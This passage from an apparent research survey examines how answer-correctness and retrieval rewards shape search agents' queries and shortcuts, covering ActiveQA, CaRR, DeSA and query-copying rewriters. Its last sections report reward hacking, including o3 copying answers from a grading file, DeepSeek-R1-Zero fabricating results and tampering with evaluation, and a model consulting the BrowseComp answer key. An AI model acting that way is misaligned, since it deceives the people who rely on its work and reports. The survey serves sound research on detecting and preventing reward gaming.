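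Suppose a user wants the capital of France and the agent sends the query "capital france". Document A is about Paris, while document B is about investment capital and mentions France in passing. The weights below are invented.

| | Weight of "capital" | Weight of "france" | Score for "capital france" | Score for "capital france france" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
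| Document B | 2.4 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

The plain query ranks B first, by 3.3 to 3.2. Writing "france" twice ranks A first, by 5.2 to 4.2, and each further repetition widens the gap by 1.1. People wouldn't repeat the word like this in speech, but a plain string of words has few other ways to show which word matters most. If the reward depends on the results, a model that happens to repeat the word scores higher and becomes more likely to do it again.

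The query "france" on its own also ranks A first, by 2.0 to 0.9. It omits half of the user's request, and in a larger collection it would return pages on French cooking and French football. With only these two documents, though, the query that repeats a word and the query that drops one would earn the same reward for ranking A first.

### ActiveQA

*Ask the Right Questions* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2017) describes ActiveQA, a Google-built forerunner of today's search agents. Its main part is a reformulator, a translation model first trained to paraphrase English questions. The reformulator sends its rewrites to BiDAF, a neural network that picks an answer out of a given text, and has access only to BiDAF's answers, not its internal workings. The answer-correctness reward gives partial credit based on how many words BiDAF's answer shares with the reference answer.

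The questions came from SearchQA, a set of more than 140,000 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, each with snippets from Google's search results. No matter how the reformulator reworded a clue, BiDAF read the same top ten snippets, though the wording could change which answer it picked from them.

BiDAF scored 34.6 out of 100 on the original test clues and 36.8 when the trained paraphraser rewrote each clue once. The full system made 20 rewrites per clue, used another network to choose among the answers, and scored 45.6. But the untrained paraphraser scored 42.9 with 20 rewrites and a similar chooser. So most of the improvement came from making many rewrites and choosing among the answers, and reinforcement learning on the wording added about 3 points.

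A follow-up paper, *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018), compared the rewrites from before and after reinforcement learning. These are some of its examples.

| What the clue asks for | After reinforcement learning | Before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The count who influenced Gandhi and wrote *War and Peace* | What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace? | Who influenced count wrote war? |
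| The explosive that has ammonia gelatin as a waterproof type | What is name is used under water with ammonia gelatin water waterproof type explosive? | Where is ammonia gelatin waterproof? |
| The highest mountain range, formed when India ran into Eurasia | What is name were tertiary period in india plowed eurasia? | What is eurasia highest mountain range? |

After training, 99.8% of the rewrites began with "What is name". Before training, only nine did, out of roughly 12,000 clues. Buck and colleagues speculate that the phrase took over because nearly every answer is a name of some kind. The average rewrite also grew from 6.3 words to 11.9, and repeated words became more common. Because these figures compare the same model before and after training, they are good evidence that the training changed the wording.

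According to the analysis, the reformulator had rediscovered two old search techniques. One is term re-weighting, in which a query relies on rare, informative words and repeats them, as in the France example. The other is stemming, which reduces words to a common root so that different forms match. The trained rewrites contained altered word forms, such as "influence" for "influenced", in 12.5% of cases. Some were not real words, such as "densey" for "dense", which BiDAF could still use because it also processes words letter by letter. While the rewrites were getting better answers, the reformulator's score on a separate paraphrasing test fell from 11.4 to 8.6.

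Buck and colleagues suggest that nothing in the task rewarded human language, and that systems like BiDAF mostly match patterns instead of understanding questions. They also argue that the clues can't be the cause, because the paraphraser had written fluent questions from the same clues, even though these had already lost their capital letters and most of their small words. But that shows only that the reformulator could write fluently. The team had also trained BiDAF on the stripped clues, so keyword strings were most like the questions in its training data. A system trained on ordinary questions might have rewarded ordinary wording.

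The fluent rewrites were not necessarily more faithful, either. The earlier Gandhi rewrite is a question about who influenced the count, which is the wrong question, and the one about ammonia gelatin is a request for a place. The trained versions read worse but keep more of the useful words. They also leave out some important ones, as in the last example, which no longer mentions the mountain range that the searcher has to identify.

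During training, ActiveQA's reformulator also sometimes settled on the same meaningless question for every clue, which is much easier to call gaming. The question still earned a fair reward because BiDAF could often guess a likely answer from the snippets alone. Adding a term that favors varied output to the training objective usually fixed the problem.

### Keywords by design

Some keyword strings result from a model's design rather than its training. In *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning*, Nogueira and Cho (2017) built a rewriter that can only choose words from the original query and from the documents that query first retrieves, so it can't add grammar of its own. Its reward is recall, measured as the share of all relevant documents that BM25 places in its top 40, so it is trained on the quality of search results and not on answers.

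For the query "Daikon Cultivation", the rewriter added "root seed grow fast-growing Chinese leaves", and the search engine then found a relevant passage it had missed. On *Jeopardy!* questions, recall rose from 23.4% to 33.7%. The rewriter also added common words such as "the", because the reward didn't penalize useless words, and its queries averaged 47 words. A second version, which chose words one at a time and took its earlier choices into account, averaged 15 words and had almost the same recall on a set of Wikipedia paragraphs (47.4% compared with 47.9%).

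The words also depended on the training task. Given the name of a community college in Connecticut, a rewriter trained on *Jeopardy!* added proper nouns such as "Tunxis" and "Quinebaug", which Nogueira and Cho attribute to proper nouns being more likely to be answers. A rewriter trained to find papers to cite added "library" and "arts center". Each had learned to add the kinds of words that usually increased the reward on its own dataset. Either would have been little help to a user who wanted to know about the college's fees.

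### Trying to keep rewrites fluent

In *Exploring Fluent Query Reformulations with Text-to-Text Transformers and Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yu and Wang (2021) wanted rewrites that a company could show to its customers, so that the customers could confirm what they had meant. This is a practical reason to care about wording even when it makes no difference to the search engine.

Researchers first tried to repair ActiveQA. When they penalised repeated words during training, the reformulator didn't learn to earn the reward. When they added a fluency score to the reward and made another change to the training method, the system earned close to the original's reward but didn't reliably produce readable questions. For example, one rewritten question ended "chan old west is it made from the is it".

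A better starting model helped more. The new reformulator was T5, a general text model, fine-tuned on question paraphrases and on pairs of badly and well-formed questions before reinforcement learning. It learned almost three times as fast and reached an answer score of about 0.37, compared with 0.38 for ActiveQA's reformulator, so the extra fluency barely lowered the score. But reinforcement learning still made the rewrites less fluent, and if training went on too long, repetition returned and the score on unseen questions fell. A separate model trained on human ratings gave 71% of the final rewrites the lowest possible mark for being well formed, though it rated the original clues even worse.

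The reward may depend very little on a query's meaning. In one example, a clue referred to a 1909 Nobel prize winner who failed the entrance exams of the university in Bologna, Italy. Before reinforcement learning, the T5 rewriter produced a question about how to prove that the winner had failed exams at the "University of Bosnia and Herzegovina, Italy". A version of ActiveQA's reformulator produced a query about an "orange nobel prize winner". Chen and colleagues report that BiDAF gave the right answer to both, and to every other rewrite they print for that clue. BiDAF presumably matched a few surviving keywords against snippets that already contained the answer. Such errors would be more likely to hurt a live search agent, because a query that names the wrong university can bring back the wrong pages.

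They also tested the T5 rewriter on real customer queries, using software that sorts each query by what the customer wants. The software was right 60.1% of the time on the original queries, 58.8% on the fluent rewrites, and 62.1% on rewrites after reinforcement learning with the software's classifications as the reward. Fluent rewriting seems to have lost some of the customers' meaning, and reinforcement learning seems to have restored it. The evidence is limited because the same software supplied the reward and did the final scoring.

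### What language-model agents write

Some projects ask language models for keywords, even though modern models can write good sentences before any training on search. *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write queries, rewarding it mainly for what the queries retrieved. It instructed the model to write Boolean expressions, which join words with operators such as AND and OR, when searching medical literature or using BM25. For dense retrievers, which compare learned representations of meaning, it instructed the model to write natural language.

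On the medical database PubMed, the trained model's queries found 65.1% of the relevant papers within the first 3,000 results. The users' original queries found 10.4%, and the same model's queries before training found 6.6%. The gain therefore came largely from training. Jiang and colleagues attribute such gains to queries that suit the retriever.

According to *Boolean queries are all you need?* (2026), Boolean searching was once the main way to use many search systems, but general-purpose search had largely dropped it by this century because untrained people struggle to write good Boolean queries. Language models can write reasonable-looking ones when prompted. Medical librarians may see nothing unusual in a query that looks strange to an ordinary user.

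In everyday use, agents' queries are shorter than the requests behind them but still recognisably based on them. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' messages had more than 20 words, while almost all of the agents' queries had fewer than 10 to 15. People typically type two to four words when they search. Most of the words in an agent's first query came from the conversation. Later queries drew more on earlier search results and became more specific, adding exact dates, places and names.

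The keyword strings look like sensible compression, with little sign of anything like "densey". *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) reports spelling mistakes in only 5% of agents' queries, compared with about 16% of human ones. On one of its datasets, agents repeated an exact query within a session 5% of the time, compared with 12% for humans. However, agents used a narrower vocabulary. Between 21% and 43% of the different words in their queries appeared only once in the whole collection, compared with 62% to 78% for human queries.

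Neither study compares models before and after training on search, so neither can show whether rewards shaped this wording. The difference from ActiveQA may arise because modern models start with strong habits of normal writing. Many training methods, including the one in *DeepRetrieval*, also penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior.

### A rewriter that learned to copy

The same kind of reward can also teach a model to leave the query unchanged. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained query rewriters with GRPO, using a reward based on how high relevant documents ranked in the top ten results. When they reproduced earlier methods, including *DeepRetrieval*, the rewriters tended to repeat the user's question word for word.

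They give several reasons why the model copied the original question. Their dense retriever, BGE, already did well with the original questions, so copying them was safe. Some earlier instructions told the model to keep the question if it couldn't improve it. BGE had also probably been trained on questions from the same benchmarks' training sets, which made it sensitive to phrasing, so a reasonable rewording could lower the score. Jiang and colleagues had noticed this sensitivity too. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, BGE scored 82.5 with the original queries but 72.2 when GPT-4o rewrote them without first writing out its reasoning.

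ActiveQA's reformulator had also sometimes barely changed the clue, for much the same reason. The reward favors whatever wording works best with the system receiving the query, which was repeated keywords for BiDAF and often the benchmark question as originally written for BGE.

Wang and colleagues tried two remedies on HotpotQA, the multi-hop dataset. They changed the instructions to encourage new wording, and they subtracted a small penalty from the reward whenever the rewrite was identical to the original. They report the penalty as 0.05 in the text but 0.02 in the results table.

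| Training condition | Share of questions changed | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to keep the question if no better one is found | 50.9% | 0.671 |
| Instructions to explore new wording | 95.1% | 0.694 |
| Instructions to explore, plus a penalty for copying | 99.8% | 0.692 |

The new instructions accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The penalty removed most of the remaining copies, and the score fell slightly, perhaps because some of the original questions could not be improved.

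GRPO's arithmetic shows how a tiny penalty could have this effect. Suppose three attempts copy a question that already gets a perfect score of 1, and a fourth adds a pointless word and also gets 1. A 0.02 penalty for copying lowers the three copies' scores to 0.98. The pointless edit then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each copy gets −0.58, the same values as if only the edit had been correct. If all four attempts copy the question, they all score 0.98, so their advantages are zero and the penalty has no effect.

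Wang and colleagues call the copying reward hacking, a common name for gaming a reward. The label fits their purpose, since they wanted the model to rewrite questions, and the higher scores in the table show that better rewrites existed. For the user, copying is about the mildest failure possible, because a copied question keeps all of its meaning. The penalty for copying is easier to game in a harmful way, since a model can avoid it by changing a single character or dropping an important word.

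### Telling adaptation from gaming

A charitable reading is that the agent is adapting its queries to the retriever, just as people type clipped keywords into search engines without being accused of cheating. A less charitable one is that the agent earns reward through a quirk of one retriever or benchmark, and the user loses something that the reward doesn't measure. The wording alone can't show which reading is right, since "capital france france" keeps the whole request and the fluent question about Bosnia does not. A few tests could help to tell them apart.

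An investigator could send the same queries to a different retriever. In *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation*, Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026) tested ten rewriting methods on nine datasets, sending identical rewrites to BM25, BGE and SPLADE, which itself adds related words to queries. Several methods reliably improved results with BM25, but those gains often shrank or turned into losses with BGE and SPLADE.

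The models in that study were following prompts and had never received a reward from BM25, so reward gaming does not explain why their rewrites failed to transfer. SPLADE may not need the extra words, and adding keywords may not move a query closer to the right documents in a dense retriever. The result is more useful as a baseline. If a trained rewriter's queries transferred worse than those of a model that had only been prompted, that would be grounds to suspect gaming. The comparison should cover several datasets, because *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) found that prompted rewriting can help or hurt dense retrieval depending on the dataset. A later section covers work by Jin and colleagues, who varied the search engine during training.

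A more direct test is for a reviewer to list the conditions in the user's request, mark each one as kept, dropped or altered, and note any that the model added. For an agent that makes many searches, the check has to cover the whole trajectory, because a good agent may look up one condition at a time. The *SearchAtlas* study came close to this when it traced which clues shaped the path to an answer, but it didn't compare trained and untrained versions of the same model, so it can't show whether a reward teaches agents to drop conditions.

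The third option is to ignore the wording and judge the results. Reviewers would see the user's question and the documents, but not the query, and would say whether the documents help. Rewards based on documents that people have labelled relevant already roughly do this, so the gains in *DeepRetrieval* are hard to dismiss as gaming. But these rewards can still be too lenient. Measuring recall within 3,000 results doesn't penalize the model for retrieving irrelevant papers, which may suit a medical review team but not someone who reads only the first page. Jiang and colleagues found that when the model couldn't reason before writing a query, it tended to expand its queries indiscriminately.

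A better check is a measure that the training didn't reward. Nogueira and Cho rewarded only recall in the top 40 results, but they also report precision, the share of the top ten results that are relevant. Precision rose slightly on all three of their datasets, for example from 7.24% to 7.52% on the Wikipedia paragraphs. Their long, ungrammatical queries therefore found more relevant documents without making the top ten results worse, which is evidence against gaming in that case.

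These checks mostly concern rewriters rewarded for the documents they retrieved. When a search agent is trained on answer correctness, its reward is less closely tied to the quality of its queries, because a poor query can still lead to a right answer. To test such an agent, researchers could save its queries from before and after training and send both sets to the retriever it trained with and to one it has never used. Reviewers could then check the conditions and the results without knowing which set they were reading.

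## Does training on answer correctness cause the shortcuts?

Most of the evidence so far comes from studying agents after training, which can't show whether the reward taught them a shortcut. To find out, researchers have to change the reward and see whether the behavior changes.

### What a causal test needs

The cleanest way to test whether correctness rewards cause the shortcuts is to train copies of one model with the same questions, search tools, and limits on text and training time, changing only the reward. Researchers then measure how each copy searches as well as how often it answers correctly. They should also repeat each run because training is partly random.

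Researchers also need to test the starting model. Suppose an agent trained only on answer correctness ignores half of a question's clues, while a copy trained on a richer reward ignores a quarter. If the starting model also ignored half, answer-only training failed to correct an existing shortcut. If the starting model ignored a quarter, answer-only training caused the agent to ignore more clues. A developer might want to change the reward in either case.

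Few studies come close to this standard. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reviews the best-known training recipes and finds that none came from a study designed to compare forms of reward. Search-R1 used exact match throughout, and ReSearch gave partial credit for overlapping words. R1-Searcher, another early search agent, compared rewards only in a side experiment with a single run.

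*HaPRL* (2026) makes a matched comparison, using agents that search images for details. Its developers trained two copies of each of four base models, one on answer correctness alone and the other on a process reward. The process reward gave higher accuracy on all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. One model's average score was 40.1 before any of this training and 34.0 after answer-only training, but a supervised stage that came first had already lowered its accuracy. The scores also don't show which shortcuts the agents took, if any.

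### A reward for supported facts

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a causal test for agents that search text. Their version of GRPO, C-GRPO, combines a reward for answer correctness with a process reward, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR).

The reward relies on the structure of the training questions, which are long chains of clues. One question asks which body took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The clues lead from a charity that raises money for three health organisations to a hospital, a city famous for its stone buildings (Kingston, Ontario), a bus terminal, a major highway and finally the road. The answer is the St. Lawrence Parks Commission.

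Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, with placeholders for the names that the agent has to find. After each attempt, a judge model reads the agent's final response. A fact counts only if it passes three checks:

- The response names every entity in the fact.
- The pages cited in the response support the fact once those names are filled in.
- The fact connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

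The rubric score is the share of the question's facts that pass. The software sends at most 20 cited addresses to the judge, to stop agents from earning credit by citing everything they opened.

The mixed reward adds this score to answer correctness with a weight of 0.3:

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (rubric score ÷ best rubric score in the group)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the best attempt in a group is correct and supports eight of ten facts, while another correct attempt supports only four of them. The best attempt earns 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The other has half the best rubric score, so it earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A wrong answer earns 0 no matter how many facts it supports.

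How much the mixed reward discourages a shortcut depends on the other attempts in the group. If all four attempts are correct, and the thorough one earns 1 while the three shortcuts earn 0.85, the thorough attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the shortcuts get −0.58. An answer-only reward would have given all four an advantage of zero. But if the group has one thorough attempt, one correct shortcut and two wrong answers, the thorough attempt gets +1.15 and the shortcut still gets +0.83, compared with +1 each under an answer-only reward. On hard questions, the mixed reward therefore still reinforces a shortcut that reaches the right answer, but less strongly.

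### What changed when the reward changed

Zhang and colleagues used two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. They first trained each with supervised learning on 832 trajectories from a stronger model, GLM-4.6. They then trained separate copies of each resulting model on the answer-only reward and the mixed reward, using the same 2,234 questions and the same limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt.

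Both copies at first made fewer tool calls as they learned to stay within the limit. The answer-only agent's calls then rose slightly before falling again, while the mixed-reward agent's kept rising.

The next table compares the three versions of the larger model. The first four rows are averages per question, out of 10.1 facts, and cover only BrowseComp questions that all three versions solved within 64,000 tokens.

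| Measure | Supervised start | Answer-only | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Facts with every entity named | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Of these, facts supported by a cited page | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Of these, facts linked to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| BrowseComp accuracy, 64,000 tokens | 12.2% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| BrowseComp accuracy, 128,000 tokens | 20.5% | 18.9% | 24.8% |

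Answer-only training lowered the number of linked facts by 0.5, and the mixed reward raised it by 0.7. So less than half of the gap between the two trained agents comes from the decline under answer-only training. Supported facts fell the most, by 0.9. The answer-only agent still named most of the entities but more often failed to support them.

On the question about the scenic road, for example, both agents correctly answered who ran the road. The answer-only agent stopped after 21 rounds without identifying the city. In its reasoning, it considered Ottawa and St. Paul, then decided that a citation for the transfer of the road was enough. The mixed-reward agent took 41 rounds and cited a source for each step from the charity to the road.

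Leaving clues unchecked is riskier when the last few fit more than one answer. A BrowseComp question asks for the nationality of a journalist whom a spy helped research a novel, and gives many clues about the spy's husband and child. After 37 rounds, the answer-only agent settled on the American columnist David Ignatius without identifying the spy, and answered "American". The mixed-reward agent ran for 54 rounds and identified the spy as Nadezhda Ulanovskaya and the journalist as Godfrey Blunden, an Australian.

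Even that attempt, which Zhang and colleagues describe as fully solved, relies on a page that doesn't fully match the question. In the question, the husband blew his cover to a group of foreign officers, but in the agent's source, an old acquaintance recognised him. The agent noticed the mismatch and cited the page anyway. If the judge accepts such citations, the mixed reward also reinforces the use of evidence that only roughly fits.

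### Accuracy with a longer budget

Doubling the text limit at test time raised the supervised model's BrowseComp score by 8.3 points and the mixed-reward agent's by 6.9, but the answer-only agent's by only 2.9. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to shortcuts, since an agent that settles on an answer early makes little use of a longer limit. Averaged over their four benchmarks, answer-only training raised the larger model's score by 6.4 points at the shorter limit but lowered it by about half a point at the longer one.

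The training limit may be part of the reason. An attempt that ran over it scored 0, the same as a wrong answer. So under the answer-only reward, checking another clue after finding the right answer risked a 0 and couldn't raise the score. The mixed-reward agent trained under the same limit and kept searching, so the limit alone can't explain the difference between the two agents. The answer-only agent might still have taken fewer shortcuts under a higher limit, but the experiment didn't vary it.

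The fall from 20.5% to 18.9% on BrowseComp could also be chance. On a test of 1,266 questions, the sampling error in the difference between two such scores is about 1.6 points. The gap between 18.9% and 24.8% is much harder to explain by sampling error, but each score comes from a single trained agent, and another training run might give a different result.

Varying the rubric's weight gives some further support. With the smaller model, a weight of 0.3 gave the best score on all four benchmarks, and raising it to 0.5 lowered every score. But a weight of 0.1 improved only three scores and lowered BrowseComp from 14.7% to 13.0%. The results for 0.3 are probably slightly inflated, because the team compared the weights on the same benchmarks it used to evaluate the final agents.

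### When the rubric was easier to game

Zhang and colleagues got a more telling result when they removed the rubric's check that facts connect to the answer. They report that the smaller agent learned to find entities that satisfied single facts but were unrelated to its answer. In the scenic road example, such an agent might collect facts about another stone-built city with a military college. The agent's BrowseComp accuracy at the longer limit fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

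This is useful causal evidence because the shortcut changed when the reward did, and in the direction one would predict from the missing check. The evidence would be stronger if the paper reported how often agents used the shortcut, but it only describes the behavior and gives accuracy scores.

Another variant gave rubric credit to wrong answers as well as correct ones. BrowseComp accuracy fell to 13.3%, below the 14.7% for answer-only training. If every attempt in a group is wrong, the one with the most supported facts scores above average, so training reinforces it. This can happen often early in training, when few attempts succeed.

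### How strong the case is for dropped constraints

The CaRR experiment gives modest evidence that training only on answer correctness makes agents leave more of a question's conditions unsupported, and better evidence that rewarding supported facts makes them support more of those conditions.

The evidence for the first claim is a drop of half a fact per question. The supervised model solved only 12.2% of BrowseComp within the shorter limit, so there are at most about 150 questions that all three versions solved, and these are probably among the easier ones. When people checked the judge model on ten trajectories, it was right about whether the cited pages supported a fact 95.1% of the time. At that rate it would make about half an error per question, which is as large as the drop. Errors that affected all the agents equally would mostly cancel out, but the human check covered only the supervised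 model.

The rubric also measures what the agent includes in its final response. An agent might check a clue but leave it out of the explanation, and the mixed reward gives credit for the explanation as well as the check. The fall in tool calls suggests that the answer-only agent did search less, but an agent can also make fewer calls because its searches are better. To separate these possibilities, researchers could look for each clue in the agents' queries and in the pages they opened, as Sang and colleagues did with *SearchAtlas*.

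One result is evidence against the idea that answer-only training teaches a general habit of cutting corners. Zhang and colleagues also had their agents write long reports on research questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade them. Answer-only training raised the larger model's score from 37.5 to 39.3, and training on the mixed reward raised it to 42.0. Its comprehensiveness grade rose from 34.3 to 36.1 and 39.8, respectively. The agent trained only on answers therefore wrote somewhat better reports than the model it started from, even though it cited fewer pages on short-answer questions.

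### Skipped, repeated and malformed searches

Wang and colleagues found in *Beyond Outcome Reward* that a small agent trained only on exact match skipped searches, repeated them or made invalid ones in about 23% of its trajectories. In those trajectories, the retrieved text contained the right answer 43.2% of the time, compared with 64.5% in the rest. For the larger, 7-billion-parameter agent, the figures were 37.4% and 67.9%.

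These faults account for a minority of failed searches. Of the trajectories that never retrieved the answer, 33.3% of the smaller agent's and 19.6% of the larger agent's had at least one fault. The other failed trajectories looked orderly.

Wang and colleagues then tried a method they call DeSA, which trains the agent to search before training it to answer. In the first stage, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if any retrieved passage contains the reference answer, whatever the agent's final answer is. The second stage returns to the exact-match reward. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter model.

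| Measure | Answer-only throughout | DeSA after search stage | DeSA after answer stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories with a fault | 23.4% | 14.6% | 7.0% |
| Retrieved text contains the answer | 59.5% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Final answer correct | 36.0% | 29.2% | 40.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that answer-only training doesn't teach agents to search well, but the share of faulty trajectories fell by half in their second training stage, where the only reward was for exact match. A plausible explanation is that the model had already learned to search, so its clean searches led to right answers often enough for the answer reward to reinforce them. If so, the effect of an answer-correctness reward depends a good deal on what the model can already do.

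A causal claim would need a fault rate for the original model, which isn't reported. A small model may well write malformed queries before any training on search. Answer-only training could have created the faults, reduced them from a higher level or left them unchanged.

Penalising the faults directly didn't solve the problem either. When Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.2 from the first-stage reward for a faulty trajectory, the fault rate after that stage fell to 5.1%. But the final agent averaged 34.7% across seven datasets, compared with 36.3% without the penalty. Training on the search reward for more than about 50 steps in the first stage also made the agent's answers much worse, even though retrieval kept improving.

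### When training ends searching altogether

*MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), a project on systems in which several agents divide the work, provides a clearer case of training changing behavior. In one version, its developers trained the searching agent on an outcome reward and tested it at intervals on the same 1,000 questions. The share of attempts that involved no search rose from 0.5% at step 300 to 100% by step 400.

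Since the agent had been searching almost every time, something in its training must have caused the change. But this is a weak example of gaming because accuracy fell from 26.0% at step 300 to 21.8% at step 400 and 19.2% at step 500. Between steps 300 and 400, the share of attempts that produced a final answer rose from 49.9% to 99.3%, while the share of those answers that were right fell from about 52% to 22%. An attempt that never finishes can't earn the reward for a right answer, so training may have favored anything that made the agent finish, to the point of lowering accuracy.

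An answer-correctness reward can also encourage too many searches if extra ones carry no penalty and occasionally help. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) removed the process reward from the training of an agent that works with both images and text, and kept the outcome reward. The agent then called its tools as often as it could.

Rewards for individual steps don't reliably produce more searching either. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compared the answer-only recipe from Search-R1 with several alternatives on five sets of questions. One alternative, IGPO, rewards each turn for the information it adds. With Qwen3-8B and one format for tool calls, answer-only training reached 49.5% accuracy with 1.7 searches per question, and IGPO reached 49.1% with 3.0. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and another format, answer-only training reached 45.5% with 2.0 searches, while IGPO reached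 29.7% with 1.0, the fewest possible.

### Needless and missing searches

The number of searches doesn't show whether an agent searched when it needed to. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined this step by step in Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, two agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B with outcome-based rewards.

For each search, Wu and colleagues asked the agent to answer the same sub-question using only its memory and what it had already read. If the answer was equivalent to the one it had given after searching, they counted the search as needless. For each step without a search, they compared the agent's claim with an answer from a stronger model, GPT-4o, and counted a mismatch as a missing search.

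| Agent | Searches counted as needless | Steps without a search counted as missing one |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| R1-Searcher | 20.2% | 63% |

Both measures probably exaggerate the problem. The first counts searches whose results matched the agent's memory, but some of these may have been sensible checks, since the agent couldn't know beforehand that the results would match. The second counts any wrong statement in a step without a search, even if the agent had the right facts and reasoned badly about them.

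On MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, Search-R1 searched more times than there were facts to link in 51.2% of cases, compared with 10.6% for R1-Searcher. Both agents had the same base model and broadly the same kind of reward, so other details of their training must matter a great deal. Neither result includes the base model, so neither shows what the training changed.

Wu and colleagues also ran a small matched experiment. They trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent for 200 more steps. One copy earned the usual reward for a right answer, and the other earned it only if the model had also been confident in its search queries, giving every token in them a probability above 0.4. The rate of needless searches was 21.1% for the first copy and 19.9% for the second, and the rate of missing searches was 42.0% for the first and 34.7% for the second. Changing only the reward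 therefore changed how the agent searched, though not by much. Both copies had already been trained on answer correctness, so the experiment can't show whether that earlier training had caused the problem.

### Confirmatory queries

None of these experiments counted confirmatory searches, so the claim that an answer-correctness reward causes them is still a conjecture. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) propose a version of it for science problems in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They found that, across eleven models, between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers came from guessing, trying candidates or recalling a formula where the problem called for a derivation.

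The researchers suggest that guessing and then verifying is a rational policy when the reward depends only on matching the reference answer, because a guess can earn the reward and giving up can't. They don't claim to have shown that training causes the behavior, and they say the natural next step is a controlled training experiment.

The argument is a sound reason to prefer guessing to giving up. But an agent can also keep investigating, and the reward favors guessing over further investigation only if guessing succeeds more often, as in the first section's example of limited budgets.

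Comparing successive versions of the same models doesn't clearly support the conjecture. The share of solutions that used a shortcut fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% in Google's Gemini Pro models. In Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8. If the newer models had more training on answers that software can check, the rates should have risen throughout under the simplest form of the conjecture. But other parts of their training may have pushed the rates down, so the comparison doesn't refute the conjecture either.

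Ren and colleagues reduced shortcuts in three models by changing the instructions, without retraining them. They told the models to commit to a derivation before solving the problem and let them say that they couldn't solve it rigorously. Shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9% of solutions, and abstentions rose from none to 22.5%. At least some of the guessing therefore depended on the instructions, whatever the models had learned from rewards.

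Ren and colleagues advise against using their audit on subjects where retrieval is the intended method, which further limits the comparison with search agents. A student who recalls a formula has skipped the derivation the problem was meant to test, whereas a search agent that recalls a candidate and checks it against every clue may have done exactly what the user wanted.

A direct test could take the three versions of a model from an experiment like CaRR and give each one the planted wrong guess that Xiao and Yu used. If the answer-only version opened less counter-evidence than the supervised model, or kept the wrong guess more often after reading it, then answer-only training would have strengthened the habit. An agent from DeSA's first stage would also be worth including, because a reward for retrieving the answer might encourage confirmatory searches too. A query that names a correct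 guess is an easy way to retrieve a passage containing the answer.

### Leaked answers

The training experiments above didn't measure the use of leaked answers either. The nearest evidence is in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tests 13 models on multi-step tasks such as processing data and analysing logs. The models work in a sandbox without network access, so they can't search the web, but some of the shortcuts resemble finding an answer key.

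In one task, an agent has to extract certain record numbers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the files in its folder, found one that belonged to the grading system and copied the record numbers from it in two calls.

Thaman's main comparison is between two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training data. After that initial training, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from supervised examples, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap was more than 11 percentage points in all four task families. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised specification gaming in four pairs of open models.

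Thaman describes the comparison as observational because all of the later training differed, not just the reward. The published numbers are also inconsistent. Thaman describes ten instances of six steps for each task family, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, but V3's rates for the four families run from 0.4% to 0.8%. The direction of the result may well hold, but the exact figures need checking.

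V3's few exploits were mostly leaks, like the copied record numbers. R1-Zero mostly skipped steps and made up the results, and its next most common exploit was tampering with the evaluation. Copying answers may therefore explain little of the gap between the two models. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always produce high exploit rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were trained with it too, and they used no exploits on the standard tasks.

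All 13 models used more exploits on harder versions of the tasks, where the honest solution took longer but the shortcuts were the same. V3's exploit rate rose to 3.9% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 similarly turned to the BrowseComp answer key after hundreds of failed searches. This pattern suggests that a training experiment on leaks should include questions the agent can barely answer honestly.

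Training on answer correctness plausibly encourages search agents to use leaked answers, but this hasn't been demonstrated. The agents in the CaRR experiment trained on the live web with a public set of questions, so they could have come across leaked answers, but the study didn't count them.

The CaRR reward would not do much to prevent copying either. A copied answer with no supporting facts would still earn 0.7. Copying gains the largest advantage when it produces the only correct attempt in a group. In a group of four, that advantage would be +1.73, the same as under the answer-only reward, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores.

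## Which changes to rewards and training questions help, and how are they gamed in turn?

Besides CaRR's reward for supported facts, developers have tried rewarding an agent's reasoning, sub-questions, formatting or decision to search. Some have kept the answer-correctness reward but changed the training questions.

### Rewarding reasoning that follows the evidence

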